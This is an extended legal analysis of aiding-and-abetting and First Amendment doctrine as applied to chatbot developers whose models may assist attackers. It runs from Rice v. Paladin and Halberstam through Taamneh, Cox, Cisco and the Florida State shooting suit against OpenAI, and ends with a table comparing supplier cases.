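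The trial judge ruled for Paladin, reasoning that the book taught murder but did not incite it. The Fourth Circuit unanimously reversed. Luttig wrote that Brandenburg protects the "mere abstract teaching" that violence is right or necessary, and that the trial judge had overlooked the word "abstract". Instructions in technique are not advocacy, so the families did not have to prove that the book would cause an imminent crime. Middle Tennessee State University's *Hit Man Manual* summarises the decision as a finding that the book prepared people for "imminent lawless action", but this misses Luttig's main point, since he argued only as a fallback that Paladin's concessions would defeat its motion even under Brandenburg.

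Those concessions also made the question of intent easy, but Luttig explained that a jury could have inferred intent without them. The book called itself an instruction book on murder and urged readers to go through with it. A jury could find that Paladin's catalogue marketed the book to would-be criminals and that the book had no genuine lawful use. Disclaimers such as "for academic study only!" did not help Paladin, because Luttig thought they were there to titillate readers.

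Luttig limited the decision. If someone copies a crime from a film or a news report, the publisher is not liable for aiding and abetting, because it did not mean to help. For manuals about activities that can be lawful, he assumed that a publisher would not be liable merely because it could foresee, or even knew, that someone might misuse the instructions. He also left the families' negligence claims for the trial court to consider. Paladin settled in 1999, before a jury could decide whether it actually had the intent it had conceded for the motion.

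### When a model writes for one reader

A tailored plan from a chatbot can resemble criminal assistance more closely than *Hit Man* did. Luttig thought the First Amendment might require a high standard of intent in some cases, partly to protect those who publish to "large, undifferentiated audiences". A chatbot that answers the station attacker is writing for one reader, and if he has stated his aim, nobody else has much interest in that text. The answer is more like Freeman's work on a client's tax return than his speeches at seminars. Luttig wrote that *Hit Man* was so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the murderer. That description is less of an exaggeration for a chatbot that revises the plan when the attacker says the police have changed their patrols.

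But nobody at the developer intended to help him, and an intention to answer users' questions in general is not an intention to help one of them kill people. A jury could not easily infer an intent to help him from the kind of evidence Luttig listed. Unlike a murder manual, a general-purpose chatbot has almost entirely lawful uses, and its developer usually trains it not to encourage violence and does not advertise it to criminals. Henderson and colleagues list speech integral to criminal conduct among the main legal risks of generative AI, but they describe such output as speech that might create liability "if a human were the one who stated it". If *Rice* requires a purpose of assisting crime, the station victims will probably fail to meet that requirement.

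The result could be different if a company removed a model's safeguards and advertised the model to people who wanted to commit crimes without getting caught. Its marketing would be evidence of intent, much like Paladin's catalogue. The company could not escape liability merely by saying that software wrote each answer and no employee knew about the attacker, since Paladin did not know what Perry was planning either.

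For an ordinary developer, the lack of human intent weakens both sides' constitutional arguments. Victims cannot easily show that the developer's words were integral to a crime, because the precedents for that argument involve people who meant to further one. But the developer also cannot easily claim that a generated plan was its own expression, since nobody there meant to say it. This leaves the interests of other users, which are strong when a chatbot explains how to load a gun, because the same explanation is useful to thousands of hunters, but weak when an attacker has announced his purpose and the model writes a plan to suit it. A court could therefore require proof of intent before imposing liability for general information, but accept less for a plan written to suit an attacker's announced purpose. That would go beyond *Rice*, which did not decide whether anything less than intent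 is enough.

### OpenAI's defence in the Florida State litigation

These arguments are now before a federal court in Florida. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and she claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) lists her claims for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, but none for aiding and abetting. *Rice* allowed an aiding-and-abetting claim to proceed and did not address negligence, so it gives her less support than the similar facts might suggest.

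Joshi responded to OpenAI's First Amendment defence by telling the court that the company could not use free speech to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI moved to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone makes criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI also has defences that do not depend on the Constitution. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes its arguments that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

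OpenAI's point about factual information is strongest if Reason is right that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal murderous intent. The answers would then resemble encyclopedia entries, and Luttig's reluctance to impose liability for foreseeable misuse would favour OpenAI. But being factual is not enough to protect the answers, since the instructions in *Hit Man* were factual too. If the evidence shows that the gunman made his purpose clear and ChatGPT tailored its answers to it, the encyclopedia comparison would be much weaker.

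Joshi's distinction between speech and conduct fits some of her complaints better than others. She says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to let someone know when police might need to investigate a planned attack, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI could do that without changing any of ChatGPT's answers, so this part of her case concerns conduct. A claim that ChatGPT should have refused to tell the gunman when the student union was busiest concerns speech, even if she calls the failure to refuse a design defect. Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia* but applied it generously, letting the design claims proceed even though the harm came through the characters' words, because the alleged defects had made those conversations possible. The judge in Joshi's case does not have to follow Conway, but if the judge does, some of Joshi's design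 claims could survive the motion to dismiss even if the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers.

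## What "knowing and substantial assistance" means

Victims who sue a developer for aiding and abetting must prove that it gave the attacker knowing and substantial assistance, even if neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects the developer. The test goes back to a 1983 case about a burglar and the woman who did his bookkeeping.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

Linda Hamilton, a secretary, met Bernard Welch in October 1975. He said he invested in coins, jewellery stores and property, and a few weeks later he moved in with her, bringing some clothes and a few gold coins, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Halberstam v. Welch*, a student summary of the case. By 1978, the couple's income was more than $1 million a year. Welch was stealing antiques and jewellery from people's homes. Hamilton kept track of the goods in their basement, did his secretarial work and accepted cheques that his buyers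 made out to her, according to Whittemore's *Halberstam v. Welch*, another student summary.

On 5 December 1980, Welch killed Michael Halberstam while burgling his home in Washington, D.C. Halberstam's widow sued, and the trial court held Hamilton liable for the killing too, although she had not been at the house and Welch had not told her he planned to burgle it. Hamilton appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against her in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Judge Wald wrote the opinion for a panel that included Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia.

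Wald drew three elements from older cases, which Mentzer, in *Reading Minds*, a 2025 note in the Columbia Law Review, sets out:

1. The person the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. The defendant must be generally aware, when giving the help, of having a role in an overall illegal or tortious activity.
3. The defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the principal violation.

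To decide whether help is substantial, courts weigh six considerations, now known as the Halberstam factors. Hamilton's case shows what each one means:

- the nature of the act assisted (a long series of burglaries, which produced goods that someone had to record and sell);
- the amount of assistance (only paperwork and banking, but a great deal of it);
- the defendant's presence or absence at the time (Hamilton was absent);
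- the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer (she was his live-in partner);
- the defendant's state of mind (Wald found "a deliberate long-term intention to participate in an ongoing illicit enterprise");
- the duration of the assistance (about five years).

A defendant can lose even if one factor favours her, as Hamilton's absence did. Nobody proved that Welch had told Hamilton where the money came from, but Wald inferred that she knew, because the two had gone from "rags to riches" while he had no outside job and she was his "banker, bookkeeper, recordkeeper, and secretary".

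Hamilton was liable for the killing because she knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime at night, and violence is a foreseeable risk of such crime. Liability required her to know about the stealing, but not about the murder. If she had believed that Welch was an antiques dealer, she would not have been liable for either.

### JASTA and its limits

Congress adopted Halberstam for terrorism cases; otherwise it might have remained a little-known local precedent. The Antiterrorism Act of 1990 lets Americans injured by international terrorism sue for three times their losses. Terrorists often die in their attacks or have no assets in the United States, so victims usually sue the banks and businesses that dealt with them. The 1990 text did not mention those who help terrorists, and appeals courts disagreed about whether it covered them.

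Congress settled the question in the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA), *Public Law 114–222* (2016). The act created liability for anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance", and named *Halberstam* as the proper legal framework.

JASTA covers few attacks. The plaintiff must be an American national, or suing on behalf of one. The attack must be a dangerous crime that appears intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government, and must have a foreign element. An aiding-and-abetting claim under § 2333(d) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2023) also requires that the attack was committed, planned or authorised by an organisation that the US government had already designated as a foreign terrorist organisation.

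The victims in the station case could not use JASTA, because their attacker was a lone gunman in the United States. They would have to rely on state law, and state courts need not follow the Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) would probably still influence those courts, because the Supreme Court based its reading of JASTA on the common-law tradition that state judges also use.

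### The attack on the Reina nightclub

A gunman trained by ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017. One of them was Nawras Alassaf, whose family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under JASTA. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), the family alleged that the companies had let ISIS use their platforms to recruit members, raise money and spread its views. The companies had received warnings about this for years through news reports, complaints and congressional hearings, but many ISIS accounts and posts had stayed up. The family also alleged that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS material to likely sympathisers, and that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS.

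The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. The appeals court reasoned that the companies had knowingly assisted ISIS because they had known for years that the group was using their platforms and had not taken meaningful steps to stop it. The court treated ISIS's whole campaign of terrorism as the wrong the companies had assisted, so the family did not have to connect the companies to the nightclub attack.

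The Supreme Court justices worried about where such liability would end. Justice Kagan asked about a bank that knows Osama bin Laden is a customer and is using his account for terrorism. Edwin Kneedler, arguing for the federal government, said the bank could be liable. Justice Alito then asked about a telephone company that learns a gangster is using his phone for mob business. "Probably not," Kneedler said. "I mean, it depends." Justice Gorsuch compared the Halberstam test to kudzu, a fast-growing vine, and asked for a way to cut through it.

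### Conscious, voluntary and culpable participation

All nine justices ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, kept *Halberstam* but warned lower courts not to treat its wording as an "inflexible code". He read it in light of older civil and criminal cases on helping wrongdoers, and concluded that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". That definition excludes people who help unknowingly, such as a courier who has no idea what is in a parcel, or under duress, such as a driver with a gun to his head.

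"Culpable" is the hardest word to define. One of Thomas's main sources was *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about a drug deal in which someone fired a gun. Prosecutors charged Justus Rosemond with using the gun or helping whoever did. The Supreme Court held that a helper must intend to assist the whole offence, and that someone who takes an active part in a drug deal has that intent if he knows, early enough to walk away, that a confederate will be armed. He is to blame because he chose to go ahead with full knowledge of the crime. Thomas wanted a similar limit in civil law, because without one a shopkeeper might have to pay for any misuse of his goods.

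According to Akerman, another law firm, the Court accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies had played some role in its activities. The family failed on Halberstam's third element. Thomas wrote that the Ninth Circuit had treated knowing assistance as a "carbon copy" of general awareness by using the companies' knowledge that ISIS was on their platforms to satisfy both. The third element concerns what defendants know about their own actions and the wrong they are assisting, so knowing that terrorists are among their customers is not enough to satisfy it.

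The family's allegations about the companies' conduct were also weak. The companies had built platforms that anyone could join, and their algorithms matched any kind of content with users who were likely to view it. Thomas called the algorithms "agnostic" about the content. Once the platforms and algorithms were running, the companies had "at most allegedly stood back and watched". The claim therefore depended on the companies' failure to remove ISIS, and the common law rarely holds people liable for failing to stop someone else's wrong. A person can be liable for an omission if the law imposes a duty to act, but the family identified no duty requiring the companies to expel such users.

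Sharing revenue with ISIS would have been an act, not an omission, but the complaint gave almost no detail about it. Thomas noted that, based on the allegations, Google could have approved just one video and paid $50 to someone connected to ISIS.

This reasoning is less helpful to a chatbot developer than to a social network. Twitter wrote nothing for the Reina gunman, but a chatbot writes something for the station attacker each time it answers him. The developer could still argue that the only decision its people made was to release a general tool, and that the victims' complaint is really that it failed to stop one man from misusing it.

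### The link to the particular attack

To be liable for aiding and abetting under JASTA, a defendant must have assisted an act of terrorism, and general help to the terrorist group does not automatically count. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the Reina attack, or even that the gunman had ever had an account on one.

Thomas did not require a direct link in every case. Hamilton did not help Welch choose or enter the Halberstams' house, but she had assisted his burglaries so systematically that she was responsible for all of them. A company could be liable for a terrorist group's attacks only if it were involved to a similar degree. "The more attenuated the nexus", Thomas wrote, the more courts should require evidence of intentional help that substantially furthered the wrong (quoted by Courthouse News). He concluded that the family had not shown that the companies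 were involved deeply enough with ISIS to be liable for every ISIS attack.

The link would be much easier to prove in the station case, because the victims could point to the attacker's own conversations about that station and that evening. They would mostly have difficulty proving knowledge.

### More of one element, less of the other

The Court also held that judges should consider knowledge and substantial assistance together, on what lawyers call a sliding scale, "with a lesser showing of one demanding a greater showing of the other".

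Suppose the station attacker gets his information from a retired guard who used to work there. If the guard only mentions that the concourse is fullest at half past five, which any commuter could have told the attacker, the victims would need strong evidence of the guard's state of mind, such as a message saying he hoped the attack would succeed. But suppose the guard draws a plan of the station, explains when the police patrols change, and meets the attacker on three evenings to revise the attacker's route. This help is so direct and unusual that a court could infer that the guard consciously joined in, even if he never said he wanted anyone to die.

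But liability always requires some knowledge. If the attacker had said he was scouting the station for a film and the guard had believed him, the guard would not be liable, however much he helped.

### Unusual services and dangerous goods

In the opinion, Thomas wrote that a business might be liable if it provided a routine service "in an unusual way" or sold "such dangerous wares" to a terrorist group that the sale amounted to aiding a foreseeable attack. When a defendant's help is more "direct, active, and substantial" than the platforms' was, he wrote, plaintiffs might succeed with "a lesser showing of scienter" (guilty knowledge).

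Plaintiffs suing a chatbot developer will want to quote this passage, but it has limits. Thomas wrote only that the Court could not "rule out the possibility" of such liability. The buyer in his example is a known terrorist group, so the seller already has reason for alarm. He also allowed for a lesser showing of guilty knowledge but did not eliminate the requirement.

As an example, he cited the Supreme Court's *Direct Sales Co. v. U.S.* (1943). Direct Sales was a mail-order drug wholesaler that sold morphine to Dr John Tate, who practised in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a community of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, which he supplied to addicts and dealers.

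In 1936, the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned Direct Sales that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source. More than 1,350 wholesalers sold narcotics to doctors, yet about 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were Direct Sales customers. The Bureau asked the company to stop listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets. It did, but kept offering discounted lots of 1,000. When Tate ordered two strengths on one form, the company sent the larger lot, told him to reorder the rest separately, and used a red sticker to suggest that he stock up while discounts lasted.

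Direct Sales argued that it had only made lawful sales to someone it knew was breaking the law. It relied on *United States v. Falcone* (1940), in which the Supreme Court had refused to convict people who supplied sugar and cans to illegal distillers. Justice Rutledge replied that almost anyone might buy sugar, but morphine sold outside the restricted legal market normally goes to addicts, just as private buyers of machine guns are ordinarily gangsters, "not hunters or small boys". Large orders that would be innocent or merely suspicious for sugar can therefore prove that a morphine seller knows what the buyer is doing, and help to prove that the seller intends to further it.

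The danger of the product was not enough on its own to convict the company, so Rutledge also relied on the volume of the sales, the years they lasted, the discounts and the profit the company knew it could make only from Tate's illegal trade. He wrote that a single or casual sale might not be a crime even if the seller knew the buyer's purpose, and he left "fairly broad latitude" for repeated sales without active encouragement. But Direct Sales was charged with conspiracy, which requires an agreement with the buyer. Aiding and abetting does not, so a plaintiff might succeed with somewhat less evidence than the prosecutors had.

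A station's busiest hour is closer to sugar than to morphine, because thousands of travellers have an innocent use for that information. Plaintiffs relying on this passage will have to show that the chatbot supplied something with few innocent uses, or that it gave the attacker an unusual kind of service.

### Justice Jackson's concurrence

Justice Jackson joined the opinion but wrote separately to say that the ruling was narrow. The case was decided on a motion to dismiss, so the Court's description of the platforms and their algorithms rested on this family's allegations. Different allegations, or a fuller record, could lead to a different result. She added that the general principles the Court had used to interpret JASTA would not necessarily apply in other areas of law.

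Her first point gives chatbot plaintiffs a reason to describe in detail what a model did for an attacker. Her second could help either side, since a state court that departs from *Taamneh* might make its test for aiding and abetting easier or harder to meet.

### The dispute over the required mental state

Thomas did not settle whether a helper must want the crime to happen or need only know that it will, a question on which courts have long disagreed. Mentzer finds support in *Taamneh* for three different answers, and compares them using a hypothetical company that sells communication devices to a business owned by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which the United States designated as a terrorist organisation in 2019. The buyer says some of the devices are for a "foreign disruption", which turns out to be a terrorist attack that injures Americans.

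If knowledge is enough, the company is liable as long as it knew that terrorism was practically certain to follow, even if it treated the Guard like any other paying customer. Mentzer's leading example is *Backun v. United States* (1940), in which a man sold stolen goods to a buyer he knew would take them to another state and resell them. The appeals court held that he had aided that crime even if he did not care where the goods went. JASTA's use of the word "knowingly" supports this view.

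If the law requires true purpose, the company is liable only when it wanted the attack to happen. This view comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Peoni* (1938), about a man who sold counterfeit money to a buyer who then resold it. Hand wrote that a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Thomas quoted this language too.

The third answer is an intent to facilitate. The company need not want anyone to be hurt, but it must mean to make the buyer's task easier, so its indifference counts in its favour. In *United States v. Moses*, a woman introduced two undercover agents to drug dealers and vouched for them. The trial judge convicted her because she had meant to help the sale go ahead, but the appeals court reversed in 1955 because she had no personal or financial interest in it. In *Taamneh*, Thomas used language close to the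 trial judge's view when he faulted the family for not alleging that the companies "intentionally provided any substantial aid" to the Reina attack.

In *Rosemond*, the justices expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun. Alito complained at the time that the majority had used knowledge and purpose interchangeably. At the *Taamneh* argument nine years later, he asked whether "knowingly" could mean "just a shade short of 'purposefully'". Trial judges have since read the *Taamneh* opinion in different ways.

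Mentzer would solve the problem by making the required mental state depend on the amount and kind of help given. If the company had supplied hundreds of specially made devices over a long period and trained the Guard's leaders to use them, knowledge would be enough. If it had made one ordinary sale, the victims would have to prove a true purpose, perhaps with a recording of executives welcoming terrorism because it would drive out their competitors. Mentzer thinks that treating knowledge as enough in every case would punish too much routine business, but that always requiring purpose would excuse people who deliberately give terrorists a great deal of help.

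This is an attractive compromise, but it goes further than the Court did. Mentzer concedes that "a lesser showing of scienter" may mean only that plaintiffs need less evidence of the same mental state, which is the more natural reading of "showing". It is also hard to read a statute that says "knowingly" as requiring purpose, even for minor help. Congress wrote in JASTA that it wanted to give victims "the broadest possible basis" for such suits, and Greendorfer and Machol (2024) argue in *Judicial Aiding and Abetting of Terror* that judges have weakened the liability Congress created.

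The answer could decide the station case. If the developer's employees had read the attacker's plan and let the chatbot go on helping him, the victims would have a serious claim under a knowledge standard. They would almost certainly lose if they had to prove purpose, because the developer would not have wanted the shooting. The outcome would be harder to predict if they had to prove an intent to facilitate, since the employees would have known what the chatbot was helping him do but might have failed to intervene out of indifference.

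## How later cases treated gun makers, banks and internet providers

Two years after *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court considered whether gun makers aid and abet the dealers who sell their guns illegally. Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than fifty gun permits a year, but traffickers buy guns in the United States and smuggle them to Mexican drug cartels. In 2021, the Mexican government sued seven American manufacturers and one distributor. According to *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (Mexico)* (Celis, 2025), Mexico's basic theory was that the companies failed to use reasonable care to prevent the trafficking.

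The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun companies over crimes other people commit with the companies' products. It allows a suit if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation caused the harm. Carelessness alone would not meet that test, so Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales, which is itself a crime.

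Mexico alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew sold to traffickers, and that they failed to impose rules on their distribution networks, such as a ban on bulk sales. It also alleged that they made products the cartels wanted, including military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names and images from Mexican history, and that they did not make serial numbers harder to remove.

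The trial judge dismissed Mexico's suit against the gun manufacturers, but the First Circuit allowed it to proceed. The Supreme Court then ruled unanimously for the manufacturers. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers.

Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion, observed that most aiding-and-abetting claims identify a particular crime that the defendant helped with. Mexico identified no such crime. It accused the manufacturers of helping with illegal sales across the whole country, so it had to show that their participation was correspondingly widespread and culpable. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico said little in its complaint about which dealers the manufacturers knew were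 breaking the law. At most, the manufacturers had been indifferent to what some dealers did. Direct Sales, by contrast, took orders for morphine from Dr Tate himself and offered him discounts.

Kagan found the other allegations no stronger. She treated the gun makers' lack of distribution rules as a failure to act, which rarely counts as aiding and abetting. Many law-abiding Americans buy military-style rifles, and pistols with Mexican themes may appeal to them as well as to the cartels. Federal law did not require tamper-proof serial numbers.

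Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because of the 2005 act, but Kagan took the term's meaning from general criminal law and from *Taamneh*, so her reasoning is also relevant to suppliers of other products. The ruling still leaves gun companies open to some suits, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises. A manufacturer that knowingly helped a particular rogue dealer make illegal sales would be much more exposed to liability.

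### An internet provider with 163,148 warnings

The gun makers could say they did not know who was breaking the law. Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had much more specific information. Sony and other music companies used a firm called MarkMonitor to trace illegal downloads to IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years.

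Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after more notices, and considered ending the account after thirteen. During the period, it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its subscribers' infringement.

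The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.* (2026). Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways.

A copyright holder can prove in two ways that a provider intended infringement. The first is to show that the provider induced it, as the companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) did by promoting their file-sharing software as a way to get copyrighted music and films without paying. The second is to show that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the maker of the Betamax video recorder won because people could use the device lawfully to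 record a programme and watch it later. Internet access also has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement. The Fourth Circuit had thought it enough that Cox supplied a service to people it knew would infringe, but Justice Thomas held that knowledge alone does not prove intent.

This rule depends heavily on copyright law. The Copyright Act does not mention liability for helping someone else infringe, and Thomas was "loath to expand" such liability beyond the forms recognised in earlier cases. JASTA, by contrast, expressly creates liability for aiding and abetting, and state courts have their own common-law rules. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies and shopping sites too, but only over their users' copyright infringement. Mann,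 in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, can imagine lawyers citing the ruling in disputes about AI systems that go wrong in ways no one intended.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the two-part rule. Under that rule, she wrote, a provider would face no liability even if a customer told it that another company had cut him off after years of piracy. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted infringement under the common law.

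Sotomayor's answer bears on the unresolved dispute about a helper's state of mind. She read *Taamneh* as requiring an intent to help the wrongdoer succeed, but she defined intent broadly. Under her definition, if someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court can find that he intended to help, even if he did not want anyone to die. She thought the facts ruled out such a finding against Cox, because a household, coffee shop or college dormitory may share one IP address and Cox could not tell which person had downloaded the music. Only two justices signed this opinion, but the majority decided the case without using aiding-and-abetting doctrine and did not reject her account of it.

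### Surveillance technology for the Chinese government

Cox gave infringers the same internet access as its other customers. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al.* (2026), by contrast, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, had helped China find and torture Falun Gong believers by supplying a product designed for that purpose. The Chinese Communist Party outlawed Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999. The plaintiffs were members of the movement and relatives of members who had disappeared.

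Sotomayor's dissent details their allegations, which no court had tested. The party wanted a national surveillance system called Golden Shield, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco's executives met Chinese leaders to win the work, and the company promised in its marketing to serve the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in the United States then built a system that identified individual Falun Gong members from patterns in their internet use. Cisco kept upgrading the system, later adding video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. Officials allegedly used the information they collected, including details about prisoners' families, to force believers to renounce their faith.

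The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco knew who its customer was and what the customer wanted to do, and worked for years on a product to help it do that. Those facts would make a strong case under the *Halberstam* factors. But the Court did not apply them, because it held 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no right to sue under the Alien Tort Statute.

The Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, lets federal courts hear certain suits by foreigners over violations of international law. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court said judges might occasionally allow new kinds of claims under it. Justice Barrett's majority opinion, which the military contractor CACI (2026) attached to a brief in another case, ended that possibility. She wrote that only Congress can create such claims, partly because they affect foreign policy. Judges therefore cannot create claims for aiding and abetting these violations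 either.

One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows a suit against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture but doesn't mention aiding and abetting. Barrett held that this omission was enough to defeat the claim. She followed *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), in which the Court refused to read aiding and abetting into a securities law that didn't mention it. In her view, "subjects" implies a causal link between the torturer and the victim, whereas aiding and abetting also covers helpers at least one step removed. Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result on this claim, although Jackson objected that a statute need not contain particular "magic words". Only Sotomayor would have let the claim proceed.

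The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* argues that the decision leaves no effective way under federal law to examine whether Cisco aided repression. That is largely right for suits under these two statutes, and the consequences may reach beyond Cisco. Three weeks after the ruling, CACI told the Fourth Circuit that the decision also required it to throw out a jury verdict over the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. But the Court did not hold that customised technology is an ordinary product, or that building it for a torturer is too little help to count as aiding and abetting. Plaintiffs who sue under JASTA or a state's common law also do not need a court to create a new right to sue.

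"Tailored" also means different things in the Cox and Cisco cases. In Cox, Thomas used the word for a product with almost no lawful use. Cisco's surveillance system was allegedly tailored to one customer and one campaign, but police could presumably have used much of the same technology to catch burglars. The system might therefore not count as tailored under Thomas's copyright test, yet still be strong evidence of knowing and substantial assistance. The gun makers' Spanish-named pistols do not clearly meet either definition, because the companies sold them to the public and many buyers had lawful reasons to want them.

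### Banks whose customers may have financed terrorism

Most of the important lower-court rulings since *Taamneh* concern money. In the Second Circuit's *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025), Americans injured by terrorists in Afghanistan, and relatives of those injured or killed there, sued Deutsche Bank, Standard Chartered and Danske Bank under JASTA. According to the Texas Bankers Association's *Not JASTA Another Pleading Requirement*, the plaintiffs alleged that the banks had served tax fraud and money laundering schemes of a kind the banks knew terrorists commonly used to raise funds.

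The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, writing that the banks may have been "indifferent or even negligent, but indifference is not enough" (quoted in JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks*, 2025). The court also required a "concrete nexus" between a bank's conduct and a terrorist attack. Helping a terrorist organisation's activities in general does not meet this requirement, according to Freshfields' *Theories of Liability Under the Anti-Terrorism Act Continue to Evolve*.

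A bank's knowledge that its customers are criminals is weak evidence that it consciously helped with a different and more distant crime. The plaintiffs might have compared the banks with Linda Hamilton, the burglar's bookkeeper, who was liable for the killing although she knew only about the thefts. But Hamilton worked for the man who committed both crimes, whereas money from a European tax fraud had to pass through other people before it could pay for an attack in Afghanistan.

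Another suit against Deutsche Bank was brought under a different statute, the Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act, which allows claims against those who benefit from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. The plaintiffs said the bank had joined such a venture with ISIS by serving ISIS-controlled banks in Iraq and fundraisers linked to al-Qaeda. On 3 August 2026, the Second Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of that suit too, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represented Deutsche Bank.

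In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the Seventh Circuit revived a suit under the same trafficking statute against a supplier that did more for its customer. The plaintiff's trafficker had advertised her on the website Backpage when she was thirteen. She alleged that the software company Salesforce had given Backpage customised software and years of personal support to help it grow, despite public reports that the site was a hub for sex trafficking. The ruling is only partly comparable with *Taamneh* because the statute covers companies that "should have known", which is easier to prove than actual knowledge.

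### Drug companies in Iraq and a cryptocurrency exchange

In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca*, American service members and their families sued AstraZeneca, Pfizer and other medical companies. The plaintiffs said that a militia, Jaysh al-Mahdi, controlled Iraq's Ministry of Health and used it to finance attacks on them. They alleged that the companies had won contracts by giving the ministry bribes and free goods that the militia could sell. The D.C. Circuit let the aiding-and-abetting claims proceed in January 2022.

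In June 2024, the Supreme Court set that decision aside and ordered the D.C. Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Taamneh*. The 2022 decision is therefore no longer binding precedent, but the Court did not hold that the claims must fail. Bribes and free goods are much harder to describe as routine services than social media accounts are. The companies could still argue that they meant to win contracts for medicine, not to help anyone attack American troops.

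Judges have ruled differently in suits against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2023, the company pleaded guilty to federal charges that included failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. Victims of Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel then sued, alleging that Binance knew Hamas was using the exchange and had deliberately avoided the checks that would have stopped it. In *Raanan v. Binance* (February 2025), Judge Koeltl, a federal trial judge in New York, let their aiding-and-abetting claim proceed.

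On 6 March 2026, the same federal trial court rejected aiding-and-abetting claims by other plaintiffs against Binance, its founder Changpeng Zhao and its American affiliate. Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit’s Decision in Ashley* reports that the plaintiffs failed to allege culpable involvement, and places the decision in a series of similar dismissals since *Ashley*. The Second Circuit's stricter approach may explain much of the difference from Koeltl's ruling, which came five months before *Ashley*. The two complaints also concerned different attacks, so the rulings do not simply contradict each other.

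### How the cases compare

The table gives each supplier's alleged knowledge and conduct. Only Cox had gone through a trial. The other rulings concerned motions to dismiss.

| Case | Product or service | What the supplier allegedly knew | Direct dealing with the wrongdoer | Departure from ordinary service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Guns | Some dealers were selling to traffickers | Manufacturers sold through distributors | No, the guns were on general sale | Companies won |
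| *Cox* (2026) | Internet access | Particular connections were repeatedly used for infringement | Yes, with subscribers, though others shared their connections | No | Cox won |
| *Cisco* (2026) | Surveillance system | China would use it to persecute Falun Gong | Yes | Yes, custom design and continuing support | Cisco won because the statutes gave no right to sue |
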